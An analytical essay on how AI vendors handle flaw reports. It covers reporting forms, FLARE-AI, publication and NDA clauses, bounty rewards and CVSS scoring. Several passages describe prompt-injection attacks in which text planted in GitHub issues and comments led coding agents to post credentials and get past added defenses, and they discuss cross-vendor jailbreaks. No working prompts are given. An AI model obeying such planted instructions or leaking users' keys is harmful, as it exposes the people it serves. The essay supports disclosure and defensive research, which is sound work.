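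Appeals are open to a wider range of people, including those who find a flaw by accident, but a researcher can appeal only after losing access. Even the 11 days that log4j waited could make her miss a conference deadline, and 30 days could be longer than the whole project. She can't continue from another account in the meantime, because Anthropic forbids banned users to do so. Appeals also don't help people who never run the test because they can't risk losing access. A vendor could reduce that fear by blocking a suspicious request and asking the user about it before suspending her, and by publishing how many appeals from researchers it receives, how many it grants and how long they take.

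## Reporting channels and forms

A researcher who fears neither a lawsuit nor a suspension may still fail to report a flaw. About a third of AI vendors have no reporting channel. When a vendor does have one, she may not find it, may choose a channel that doesn't accept her report, or may give up halfway through the form.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025 while designing FLARE-AI, a website for reporting AI flaws. They found that many AI researchers did not know of the labs' reporting channels, and that AI researchers were less aware than software security experts of coordinators such as CERT/CC. The paper gives no counts, so it is unclear how common this lack of awareness is.

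Even a researcher who finds a channel may not know if it is the right one. OpenAI has one form for harmful content and another, on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, for security flaws, and some problems could go to either. Google divides prompt-based attacks into four categories, accepts three of them in its reward program, and sends content violations elsewhere. If a planted sentence makes an agent write something dangerous, the researcher has to decide whether she has found a prompt injection or a content problem before she can report it. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) suggests that this disorder is why many jailbreaks end up on social media.

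Directories can help researchers find where to report a flaw. disclose.io's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards & Tools* links to a search tool that finds an organization's security contact, and FLARE-AI has a page that explains when to use each of 15 reporting systems. But researchers have to know these directories exist. A vendor could reach more people with a "Report a flaw" link inside the product and a sentence in its policy such as "If you write to the wrong team, we will forward your report."

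### Twelve reporting systems

Longpre and colleagues also compared 12 prominent reporting systems, using forms they accessed between July 2025 and January 2026. The first four systems in the table accept reports only about the company's own products, and the rest accept reports about anyone's.

| System | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports | Coordinates with other organizations | Route to publication |
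|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google (AI rewards) | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI (harmful content) | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No | No |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | 4 | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Yes | No |
| MITRE ATLAS (attacks on AI) | 15 | 53 | No | Yes | No |
| AI Vulnerability Database | 6 | 13–19 | No | No | Yes |
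| 0DIN | 9 | 10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes | No | Yes |
| AIAAIC (incidents and controversies) | 9 | 10 | No | No | Yes |
| OECD framework | 7 | 29 | No | Yes | Yes |

Three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, eight coordinate with other organizations, and nine offer a route to publication. The second figure probably overstates how much coordination happens, because it counts every system that has a process for sharing reports, even if people rarely use it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw.

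The systems also serve different purposes, which partly explains why the number of fields ranges from 7 to 53. CISA's form is for cybersecurity incidents at organizations, and the AI Incident Database mostly collects harms reported in the news. None of the 12 belongs to a company that mainly builds tools on other companies' models, so the comparison doesn't cover the forms a researcher would use to report flaws in most coding agents.

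### Short forms and usable reports

Staff need to reproduce a flaw before they can fix it, and the model's name is seldom enough for that. Claude, for example, comes in several families and versions, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or other companies' products, such as Cursor. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, the version, how the reporter accessed it and where the reporter was, since location affects which laws apply. Most of the 12 reporting systems collect only the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. Staff also need to know whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, so that they can judge how urgent the report is, but only CERT/CC's and Google's forms have a field for this.

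The experts who find flaws wanted simple forms and warned that long ones would put people off, while the experts who receive reports wanted more detail. Either group could be right, depending on how many people each added field drives away. Suppose 100 people start a form, and each required field makes 2% of those remaining give up. With 6 required fields, 89 people finish, and if half of them supply enough detail, the vendor gets about 44 usable reports. With 20 required fields, only 67 finish, but if 80% of those supply enough detail, the vendor gets about 53. If each field instead drives away 5%, the short form produces about 37 usable reports and the long one about 29. Vendors could measure these rates from their own records, but none of the 12 seems to have published them.

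The number of fields in a form is a rough measure of the work needed to fill it in. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form has 7 fields and covers 11 of the roughly 30 kinds of information in the comparison, while its form for harmful content has up to 15 fields and covers 8. One large text box can hold a whole report, but staff then have to search it for the version number.

### Anonymous reports

There may now be only two systems that allow anonymous reports, because Anthropic's form seems to have belonged to the unpaid program that the company has since closed.

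Leaving her name off a report protects a researcher less when she has tested a hosted model, because the vendor has a log of her prompts. The exact prompt and time help the vendor's staff reproduce the flaw, but can also lead them to her account. Some developers asked for a way to identify the session in which the flaw occurred. A vendor that wants anonymous reports should therefore make the name field optional and also promise: "We will not use the details of an anonymous report to find out who you are or to act against your account."

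Anonymity also makes it harder for staff to ask the researcher questions. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) recommends a web interface through which an anonymous researcher can stay in touch while the vendor reproduces and fixes the flaw. Many companies offer only an email address. Bugcrowd published a similar recommendation by one of Longpre and Appel's co-authors, but it sells such interfaces and so has an interest in promoting them.

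### One flaw in several products

Suppose the coding agent that leaks access keys can run on a model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and the planted text works with all three. The agent's maker and each lab could act on the flaw, so the researcher has four companies to tell. If she also wants to warn the makers of other agents, she might write to CERT/CC and the AI Vulnerability Database, bringing the total to six reports.

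The labs' three security forms and the two other forms have 62 to 87 fields in total, of which 36 or 37 are required. The agent's maker may have a sixth form. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more. At that rate, six reports would take about four hours, assuming an eight-hour day.

In the model of the decision to report, the fourth or fifth report is especially hard to justify because the researcher has already gained the experience, and perhaps the credit, from the first. Another report may offer her little beyond a small chance of another reward. If a single report were routed to all six organizations, each additional recipient would take her almost no extra effort, and they would all get the same facts on the same day.

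A coordinator can already provide much of this. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two jailbreaks that worked with almost the same wording on several companies' chatbots. One affected eight services and the other seven. A different person reported each jailbreak, and the center contacted the vendors. It notified five of them on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, then published on April 25. The first five had 50 days before publication, while X had 17. Automatic routing might have given X more time, but only if the reporters already knew that its chatbot was affected.

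The case also shows that routing a report to vendors doesn't settle whether the flaw is in scope. The center's notice includes a statement from only one vendor, DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than a vulnerability in its system's architecture. The researcher with the leaking agent could likewise get four different scope decisions on one report.

Routing a report to several companies can also add legal risk for the researcher, because one company's safe harbor doesn't bind the others. In the earlier model, a credible safe harbor cut the chance of legal trouble to 0.2%, for an expected cost of $100. If she sends a report to ten companies, and each has an independent 0.2% chance of causing trouble, the total chance is about 2% and the expected cost is nearly $1,000. She should therefore be able to choose the recipients and withhold her name from some of them.

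Reports also take up the recipients' time. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the open-source project curl, writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) that assessing a report takes hours to days. If a mistaken report takes three hours to reject, sending it to ten organizations wastes 30 hours of staff time. Recipients could avoid some of this work if they could see one another's conclusions, or if a coordinator checked the report first.

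### The 2025 proposal and FLARE-AI

Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes how people who found a flaw either emailed the developer and heard no more, or shamed the company on social media. To replace this practice, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and 33 co-authors, March 2025) proposed a standard flaw report, legal wording to protect researchers, bounties that cover safety as well as security, and, most ambitiously, a Disclosure Coordination Center for AI. According to Longpre and Appel, the center would send each report to everyone who could act on it, including model developers, hosting services and app makers. It would also set a delay before sensitive flaws were made public, and handle vendors' requests for more time.

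FLARE-AI puts the standard report and the routing into software. Its form has eight steps, beginning with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The answers to the first two questions sort the report into one of four types (real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard), so a reporter doesn't need to know these terms. The researcher with the leaking agent would answer no, yes and no, and the form would presumably classify her report as a vulnerability.

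In the second step, she selects the affected systems and can add her contact details. Later steps cover the harm, a description, instructions for reproducing the flaw, evidence, and her plans for publication. The software hides questions that don't apply, such as those about attackers when the flaw has no malicious use. Six fields are required, and the longest path through the form has about 30. In the last step, she downloads the report in a format that other organizations' software can read, and chooses recipients from a list with likely ones already selected. FLARE-AI doesn't store the report by default, and she can send the file herself.

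The label on one form field could affect researchers' fear of breaking usage terms. An early version of the form called the field "Policy violations", which seemed to imply that the reporter was admitting wrongdoing, so the designers renamed it "Potential policy violations". The new label doesn't fully solve the problem. In Longpre and colleagues' sample report, about extracting part of a model's weights, this field includes a statement that the attack may have broken the vendor's terms on reverse engineering. A researcher who followed this example would be sending the vendor evidence against herself. The label could instead be "Rules that the AI system's behavior may have broken".

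FLARE-AI launched as a demonstration on July 1, 2026. Zhu and colleagues wrote that it delivered reports to only a few organizations, which they did not name. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* identifies one connection, to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to receive reports. CERT/CC staff review the reports and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026) reports that CISA launched its own replacement for VINCE in September, so that connection may need rebuilding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on FLARE-AI's design, but that doesn't mean they have agreed to receive its reports. For now, a researcher who selects six recipients should check with each that her report arrived.

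Nobody has shown that FLARE-AI, or any improved form, brings in more reports. The only published evidence of use comes from the consultation, in which security researchers tried prototypes on real flaws they had found earlier. They pointed out problems such as ambiguous terms and missing "unknown" options, which the designers fixed. But these researchers had already agreed to fill in a form, so we can learn little from them about people who would otherwise stay silent. Longpre and colleagues leave the effect on reporting rates to future research. Any such study should count distinct flaws, because routing can turn one submission into ten reports.

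Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, raised two other difficulties in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026). A reporting system has to cope with a flood of minor issues, and it needs the backing of a credible organization. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 could provide that backing. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology run a voluntary reporting program and set up a national database of AI flaws. Members of the FLARE-AI group advised on the bill, and it defines a flaw almost exactly as FLARE-AI does. However, it contains no legal protection for people who report, so it would do little for a researcher who stays silent out of fear.

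### Evidence that is illegal to hold

An image generator may produce sexual images of children. Keeping or sending such an image may be a crime even if the person only wants to report the flaw, so a researcher who follows ordinary reporting instructions and attaches a screenshot as proof could be breaking the law. Longpre and colleagues call these strict-liability cases, meaning that good intentions may be no defense. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database had guidance on this in its reporting form, although Google's program directs researchers to a separate form for illegal content.

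Child safety experts recommended separating the evidence from the flaw report. The reporter would send prompts and images to an authority such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children or the UK's Internet Watch Foundation, following its instructions. FLARE-AI would receive only a sanitized report. Some experts also wanted to remove the free-text boxes from such reports, because even a detailed description might count as distributing illegal content.

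FLARE-AI is stricter. If a reporter answers yes to the question about child sexual abuse material, the site directs her to the authorities and blocks the standard submission. This keeps illegal material out of the system, but the vendor may not learn through FLARE-AI that its model can produce such material.

A vendor's own policy could close that gap with a clause like this one:

"Do not try to make our products generate sexual images of children. If one appears, stop testing. Do not copy the image or send it to us. Contact the hotline below and follow its instructions about evidence. Then tell us only which product and model you used, and when."

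The product, model and time should be enough for the vendor to find the event in its own logs, unless the model runs on the researcher's own computer, in which case the vendor has no log of what it produced. The vendor would also need a lawyer to check the clause in each country where it invites reports.

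## Confidentiality and the right to publish

Once the right team has a researcher's report, the vendor usually wants her to keep the flaw secret for a while. Disclosure policies deal with this in four ways:

- A *fixed delay* lets her publish after a set period, such as 90 days, or earlier if the vendor releases a fix.
- A *vendor veto* lets her publish only when the vendor agrees.
- A *program-wide non-disclosure agreement* (NDA) is a contract that she signs before she starts testing. It can cover everything she learns in the program, including findings that the vendor rejects.
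- *Silence* means that the policy has no rule on publication, so she has to guess what the vendor will tolerate.

A request to coordinate the timing of publication can act as a veto. In its bounty rules of May 2026, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks "only that you coordinate the timing". But it also asks them not to disclose even the existence of a flaw until they have received written confirmation. The rules set no deadline for this confirmation, so a researcher who gets no answer may have to wait indefinitely. Disclosing the flaw anyway would be a legal risk, because Anthropic's safe harbor depends on a good-faith effort to follow the policy.

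### What each clause costs an academic

In the earlier model of the decision to report, the researcher would lose $200 on average by reporting. Suppose she is now an academic, and a paper about the flaw is worth $3,000 to her. She could also publish without telling the vendor. That would save her the work of reporting but might raise the chance of legal trouble from 1% to 3%, so publishing alone is worth $3,000 − 0.03 × $50,000 = $1,500. If she expects to keep a share *a* of the paper's value when she reports first, reporting is worth

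*$3,000 × a − $200*

| Clause | Share she expects to keep | Value of reporting | Her best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay of 90 days | 90%, because a rival might publish first | $2,500 | Report, then publish |
| Veto by a vendor that usually agrees | 60% | $1,600 | Report |
| Veto by a vendor that usually refuses | 30% | $700 | Publish without reporting |
| Silence | Her own guess | −$200 to $2,800 | Report if her guess is above about 57% |

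These invented figures illustrate how a strict veto can backfire. The vendor wants time to fix the flaw before anyone hears of it, but instead learns of it from the paper. A fixed delay also lets the researcher plan to submit to a conference that takes place after the delay ends.

A researcher signs an NDA before she has found anything, so it affects whether she joins the program rather than whether she reports a flaw. If joining means giving up a paper worth $3,000 to her, a $50,000 prize makes up for the loss only if she has at least a 6% chance of winning, not counting her time.

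None of these clauses matters to a bug hunter who never meant to publish, which fits the low rating bug hunters gave to permission to publish. However, disclosure clauses had the largest estimate in the study of 111 programs.

### HackerOne's default rules

Anthropic and GitHub both receive reports through HackerOne, so the platform's rules can fill gaps in their own. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, as of July 27, 2026, give companies several settings:

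| Setting | Vendor has fixed the flaw | Vendor has rejected the report |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Public within 30 days of a request, unless either side objects | Both sides must agree |
| Mutual agreement | Vendor must approve | Vendor must approve |
| Disabled | No publication | No publication |
| Private program | No publication by default | No publication by default |

Under the default setting, a researcher finds it harder to publish a report the vendor rejected than one it accepted. This seems backwards, because a vendor that closes a report as "informative" has decided that the behavior is not a vulnerability and should have little reason to keep it secret. The researcher also gets no reward, so publication may be all she can still gain.

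A researcher may publish without the vendor's permission if the vendor has ignored her formal request for 180 days and she has followed up at least every 30 days. The vendor can prevent this by refusing the request or by forbidding such publication in its own policy. Anthropic's requirement of written confirmation probably amounts to such a ban.

HackerOne advises people who intend "any form of public disclosure" not to take part in private programs. An academic who follows this advice will stay out of them. A researcher invited to the private program of GitHub, the agent-tool vendor in the table below, should therefore check whether accepting means giving up the right to publish.

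### Publication terms at the labs

The labs' security programs mostly rely on coordination or a veto, while their programs for dangerous jailbreaks rely on NDAs.

| Program | Who may take part | NDA | When she may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, security | Anyone whom sanctions don't exclude | None mentioned | After written confirmation |
| Anthropic, jailbreaks | Experienced researchers, by application or invitation | Required | Depends on the NDA |
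| OpenAI, security | Open to the public | None mentioned | After a fix, on a timeline she coordinates with OpenAI |
| OpenAI, safety | Open to the public | None mentioned in the announcement | Not stated in the announcement |
| OpenAI, biology | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | Required | Depends on the NDA |
| GitHub, coding agent | Anyone in the public program, invited researchers in the private one | Private program confidential by default | HackerOne's rules, unless GitHub's policy differs |

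Google's AI reward program also has a route to publication, according to Longpre and colleagues' comparison of reporting systems. They say the same of Anthropic's program, so their category can include routes that the vendor controls.

When OpenAI opened its security bounty, researchers had to keep flaws confidential until its security team authorized release. The team aimed to do so within 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023). The policy gave OpenAI a veto over publication, since a researcher who had heard nothing after 90 days still lacked permission.

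OpenAI's newer terms are in its policy on CVEs, the public identifiers that security teams use to track known vulnerabilities. OpenAI (2025) asks researchers not to share details while it works on a fix, and promises to coordinate a timeline with them afterwards. It sets no limit on how long the fix may take. But the request seems to lapse if OpenAI rejects the report, since no fix is then under way. This is better for researchers than HackerOne's default. However, researchers may have trouble finding the policy because the details are not on OpenAI's main security page.

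The biology program has much tighter rules. OpenAI (2026) made it an ongoing private program in July and doubled the top reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the whole biosafety challenge. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign an NDA. Anthropic also requires an NDA and offers up to $35,000 for similar jailbreaks, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

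Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the forum post describes what the NDAs cover. An NDA that covers only working prompts would let a researcher publish how many attempts she needed or which kinds of attack failed. A broader one might forbid her to mention that she took part. She should ask whether the NDA covers techniques she knew before she signed, and whether she may use the same techniques to test other companies' models.

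The companies' publication rules don't clearly cover jailbreaks submitted by researchers outside these programs. Anthropic's rule refers to vulnerabilities, not to emailed jailbreaks. OpenAI's CVE policy also excludes jailbreaks, so its request for confidentiality doesn't clearly apply to them. A vetted expert may therefore have to keep quiet about a jailbreak that someone outside the program could post online without breaking any stated publication rule, although that person may still have broken the usage terms.

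Anthropic's terms also became less generous when it merged its unpaid program into the bounty. In the old rules, Anthropic promised to "collaborate expeditiously" with researchers to support timely disclosure, and asked them to send separate reports to every affected AI company. The current rules omit both passages. Anthropic still promises never to restrict reports of similar flaws in other companies' services, so a researcher should be able to warn three vendors about the same planted sentence. But she might be unsure whether she can send the second vendor the proof she gave Anthropic, because the confidentiality rule covers "any details" and any third party.

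### OpenAI's rules for other companies' flaws

OpenAI also finds flaws in other companies' software and has written rules for publishing them. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) has the same default as its CVE policy, which is to keep the flaw private and cooperate on publication. But it allows OpenAI several exceptions that the CVE policy doesn't allow outside researchers.

| Situation | OpenAI reports another company's flaw | A researcher reports OpenAI's flaw |
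|---|---|---|
| The vendor is working on a fix | Usually stays private | OpenAI asks her to stay silent |
| The vendor can't be reached or doesn't respond | OpenAI may publish | No exception listed |
| The vendor has not acted diligently | OpenAI may publish | No exception listed |
| Attackers are using the flaw | OpenAI may publish | No exception listed |
| The two sides disagree about severity or patching | OpenAI may publish | No exception listed |
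| A coordinator such as CISA could help | OpenAI may tell it without the vendor's consent | No exception listed |

OpenAI also generally stays out of other companies' bug bounty programs. It doesn't explain why, but staying out lets it avoid their confidentiality terms. Outside researchers who want a bounty from OpenAI must accept its confidentiality terms.

OpenAI does not commit to publishing on a fixed date. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (OpenAI, 2025) calls this stance "developer-friendly" and says OpenAI expects its models to find more bugs of greater complexity, which may take longer to fix. This is a reasonable concession to a volunteer who maintains free software, but a less persuasive reason for a large company to give outside researchers no deadline.

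The difference between the two policies is partly justified. OpenAI can fix its hosted products for all users at once, whereas users of other software often have to install an update, so they need a public warning more. But this doesn't explain why a researcher should stay silent if OpenAI fails to reply or if attackers are already using the flaw. OpenAI could remove most of the imbalance with one sentence: "You may publish a flaw in our products whenever our own policy would let us publish a flaw in yours."

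Anthropic's position is similarly uneven. When it uses Claude to find vulnerabilities in open-source software, it gives maintainers a limited time before it publishes the details (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026), but it sets itself no time limit when it receives a report.

A fixed delay also has drawbacks. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Some maintainers may still have had time left before the deadline, and others may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic. But if maintainers can't keep up, publishing at the deadline can expose users before a patch exists.

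### The case for secrecy

If a researcher publishes a bug in a text editor, its users can protect themselves by installing an update or switching to another editor. The people endangered by a published jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon have no such option, and most of them have probably never used the model.

A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, as both of the CERT Coordination Center's examples did. A researcher who publishes as soon as one company has fixed its model could therefore help attackers jailbreak the others.

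Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks includes a score for how easily attackers can obtain the jailbreak. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score on this measure, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Anthropic adds this to scores for how much the jailbreak gives attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easily they can use it. Anthropic may also raise the rating when a jailbreak will take a long time to patch.

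The scale gives the lowest possible rating to a jailbreak that adds nothing to attackers' existing tools, whether or not anyone has published it. Keeping such a jailbreak secret protects nobody, so a policy that treats all jailbreaks alike gives up useful research for little benefit.

A score of zero for confidential jailbreaks is also optimistic, because somebody else may find the same technique. If there is a 5% chance each month that an attacker finds it, the chance that one has found it is about 14% after three months and 46% after a year. A publication deadline protects users if it makes the vendor fix the flaw in three months instead of twelve. But if the fix would take a year anyway, publishing the working prompt after three months gives every attacker nine months to use it.

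The right delay before publication depends largely on how fast the vendor can fix the flaw. Retraining a model can be slow, but a vendor can often block an agent's access to a user's keys without changing the model. A 90-day delay seems reasonable for most agent flaws. For a dangerous jailbreak, the researcher could publish the type of weakness, the products it affects and her test results, but withhold the prompt.

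Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, who use its Mythos model to find vulnerabilities, originally had to keep their findings within the program. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic changed this rule in May 2026 to let partners share findings with outsiders, including regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, as long as they followed responsible disclosure standards.

### Agent flaws fixed without an advisory

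Aonan Guan's reports to Anthropic, Google and GitHub are the best-documented cases of vendors paying for agent flaws without warning users. Guan planted instructions in the titles, descriptions or comments of a software project on GitHub. Anthropic's agent posted stolen credentials in a public comment, and Google's agent publicly posted its own access key. GitHub had added further defenses to its agent by filtering the data available to it, scanning for secrets and restricting network access. Guan got past all three, according to a copy of his own write-up on ThreatCluster.

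The dates in this table come from a timeline in BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat*, and the last column from The Next Web.

| Agent | Guan's report | Payment | Public notice from the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | October 17, 2025 | $100 on November 25, 2025 | A change to the documentation, but no advisory or CVE |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | October 29, 2025 | $1,337 on January 20, 2026 | No advisory or CVE |
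| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | February 8, 2026 | $500 on March 4, 2026 | No advisory or CVE |

People who run such tools often stay on one version until they have a reason to change it. Their vulnerability scanners won't flag the old version if the flaw has no CVE, and their security staff may not know to look for it without an advisory. They also won't know to replace keys that an attacker could already have stolen.

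When a vendor keeps a report confidential, other vendors stay exposed too. Anthropic paid Guan 75 days before he reported the related flaw to GitHub, but it kept his earlier report to itself. If Anthropic had published an advisory on the day it paid, GitHub could have checked its own agent that winter, though nobody can tell whether it would have.

Outsiders also can't check whether a fix works, or even whether there is one. BestHub lists a November 25 fix by Anthropic, while The Next Web mentions only the change to the documentation. An advisory that named the affected versions and described the change would have shown whether there was a fix. Other researchers could then have tested whether a slightly different planted sentence still worked.

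Cursor likewise published no advisory when it fixed the flaw that Manifold Security had found in its command-line agent.

Vendors may stay quiet because a fix for prompt injection is rarely complete. If a vendor has blocked one route to a user's keys but suspects that others remain, an advisory could point attackers towards them. The Next Web attributes the silence partly to the lack of an established framework for disclosing agent flaws, but vendors can use the existing CVE system for at least some of them. Anthropic's Git MCP server, which connects agents to code repositories, has three CVEs. OpenAI generally assigns a CVE to an important, exploitable flaw in software that it distributes, including when users must act to resolve it. That could cover flaws in an agent tool that users install and update themselves. OpenAI generally doesn't assign CVEs to problems on its own servers, including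 flaws in hosted agents.

None of this involved a gag on the researcher, since Guan published his findings. A right to publish therefore isn't enough to keep users informed, because many researchers will take the payment and move on. In the model's terms, a vendor that fixes flaws silently also lowers *V* for anyone who reports in order to protect users or earn credit. TechTarget made a similar criticism of OpenAI's original bounty, noting that NDAs deprive hunters of credit and let vendors patch silently. A policy for the imaginary coding agent could address both problems:

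"You may publish when we release a fix or 90 days after your report, whichever comes first, even if we reject the report. You may warn other affected companies at any time. If a working prompt could cause serious harm before we can fix the problem, we may ask you to leave it out. When we fix a flaw that may have exposed users, we will publish an advisory within 30 days."

### What outside evaluators may publish

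Some outside evaluators of AI models now have stronger publication rights than people who report flaws through a bounty program. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports. Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

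OpenAI described its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A right to redact is much weaker than the veto in a typical bounty and weaker than the editorial control that some companies demanded in the permission study, though how much weaker depends on what the company counts as confidential.

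An earlier example suggests that redactions can be small. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for assessing the risks of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. OpenAI asked METR to remove a comparison between a published paper and an earlier draft because it considered the draft confidential. METR removed the comparison but left its conclusions unchanged, and it told readers about the edit, which matters because they can then ask about what is missing.

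Redaction still limits what others can check. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, its evidence included five passages that the public version omits, along with answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark the conclusions that relied on nonpublic evidence, but readers have to trust its reading of that evidence.

Companies choose these evaluators and have time to negotiate with them. A bounty program can't do that with every stranger who finds a flaw, though it could still adopt the principle that the vendor may remove dangerous details but not block the whole paper. In the academic's example, if leaving out the working prompt reduced the paper's value by a fifth, reporting would be worth $2,200 to her, compared with $1,600 under a veto that the vendor usually waives.

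## Rewards, response times and rules against poor reports

A researcher who has found a flaw can check a reward table for what the vendor pays for each kind of flaw. She can use a severity scale to judge how the vendor will probably classify hers, and a promised response time to see how long she may wait for an answer. Many of these clauses date from when a report took hours to write. AI tools can now write one in minutes, and some programs have responded by ending payment or threatening people who send bad reports.

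### Reward tables

A table that gives only the maximum reward can mislead. The open-source project curl once offered up to $10,000 for a critical vulnerability, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026). Partway through that bounty program, Stenberg counted 477 reports, 73 confirmed vulnerabilities and $84,260 in payments in *curl bug-bounty stats*. The average payment was about $1,220 per rewarded vulnerability, but only $177 per report.

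Some bug hunters allow for this. Three of the 24 that Akgul and colleagues interviewed looked mainly at the pay for low- and medium-severity bugs, because they thought they were unlikely to find a critical one. Seven said the table was a poor guide to their earnings, which depended more on how many bugs they expected to find and on bonuses.

AI companies also publish mostly maximums:

| Program | What it pays for | Published reward |
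|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Critical flaws in products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Up to $30,000, or $100,000 for exceptional findings, before bonuses |
| OpenAI, safety | Reproducible, high-severity safety problems, including hijacked agents | Up to $7,500 at launch |
| OpenAI, biology | A universal jailbreak | $50,000 |
| Anthropic, security | A report that leads it to document a risk | $100 |
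| Anthropic, jailbreaks | A universal jailbreak | Up to $35,000 |
| Google, AI products | Attacks with a security impact | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| 0DIN | Bypassing a model's safeguards | $500 to $1,000 |

The first row dates from November 2026, when OpenAI quadrupled its security rewards, according to *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr* (Schock, 2026). Google pays far more for some conventional flaws. *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the company offers $250,000 for research that demonstrates full administrative control of its cloud.

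A researcher who makes Codex leak access keys can't tell from these figures what OpenAI might pay her, because OpenAI may move her report between its safety and security programs, which have very different maximum rewards. The safety program's rules also let OpenAI decide whether to pay and how much, according to SecurityWeek. Researchers could better predict their reward if the rules said, "If a report qualifies for both programs, we pay the higher amount. We pay at least $500 for any flaw we fix."

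A contest is another way to pay for jailbreaks. The security company Gray Swan relaunched one in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). A fixed prize fund limits the sponsor's costs even if hundreds of people find variants of one jailbreak. But someone who finds a flaw between contests gets no prize.

### How a software severity scale scores a model flaw

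Many software programs measure severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the basic score for a flaw that harms only the component it is in is the sum of two numbers, rounded up to one decimal place:

*exploitability = 8.22 × access × complexity × privileges × interaction*

*impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]*

*C*, *I* and *A* stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The standard assigns a number to each possible answer, and the score is zero if all three losses are zero.

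Suppose a coding agent sends a programmer's keys to an attacker when she opens a project that contains text the attacker planted. The attacker works remotely (0.85), needs no special conditions (0.77) and has no privileges on her machine (0.85), but she has to open the project (0.62). Exploitability is therefore 2.84. The stolen keys are a serious loss of confidentiality (*C* = 0.56), so the impact is 3.60. The total rounds up to 6.5, a "medium" score. The table compares this with some variants.

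| Flaw | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaks keys when the programmer opens a project | 6.5 | Medium |
| It leaks them without any action by the programmer | 7.5 | High |
| It leaks them when she opens a project, but only under conditions the attacker can't control | 5.3 | Medium |
| A user gets weapon instructions through a jailbreak, and the scorer sees no damage to the system | 0.0 | None |
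| The same jailbreak, if the scorer counts the bypassed safeguard as a small loss of integrity | 4.3 | Medium |

CVSS works reasonably well for the leak, because the harm is a loss of data, but badly for the jailbreak, whose victims are outside the system. OpenAI would pay $50,000 for a universal biology jailbreak that a CVSS scorer might rate at zero. The scale also has no field for how often an attack succeeds. A scorer might treat an unreliable attack as more complex and lower the score, though such attacks can still be dangerous.

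Even some software projects reject CVSS. The curl project calls it "a broken system" in its disclosure policy and instead uses four words, from "low" to "critical", each with a short description. An AI vendor could do the same and include harm to outsiders in its descriptions. But a researcher can infer little about her reward from a severity rating unless the vendor ties rewards to ratings. Anthropic, for example, paid Aonan Guan $100 for a critical flaw.

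### "Within five days" and "as soon as possible"

Bug hunters rank poor responsiveness as their greatest challenge, so a promised response time should be worth a good deal to them. Its value depends on whether they can tell when the vendor has broken the promise:

| Wording | What she knows after a month of silence |
|---|---|
| "We will respond as soon as possible." | Nothing, because the vendor may still be doing its best |
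| "We aim to respond within five working days." | The vendor has missed a target, but broken no promise |
| "A member of our staff will reply within five working days." | The vendor has broken its promise |
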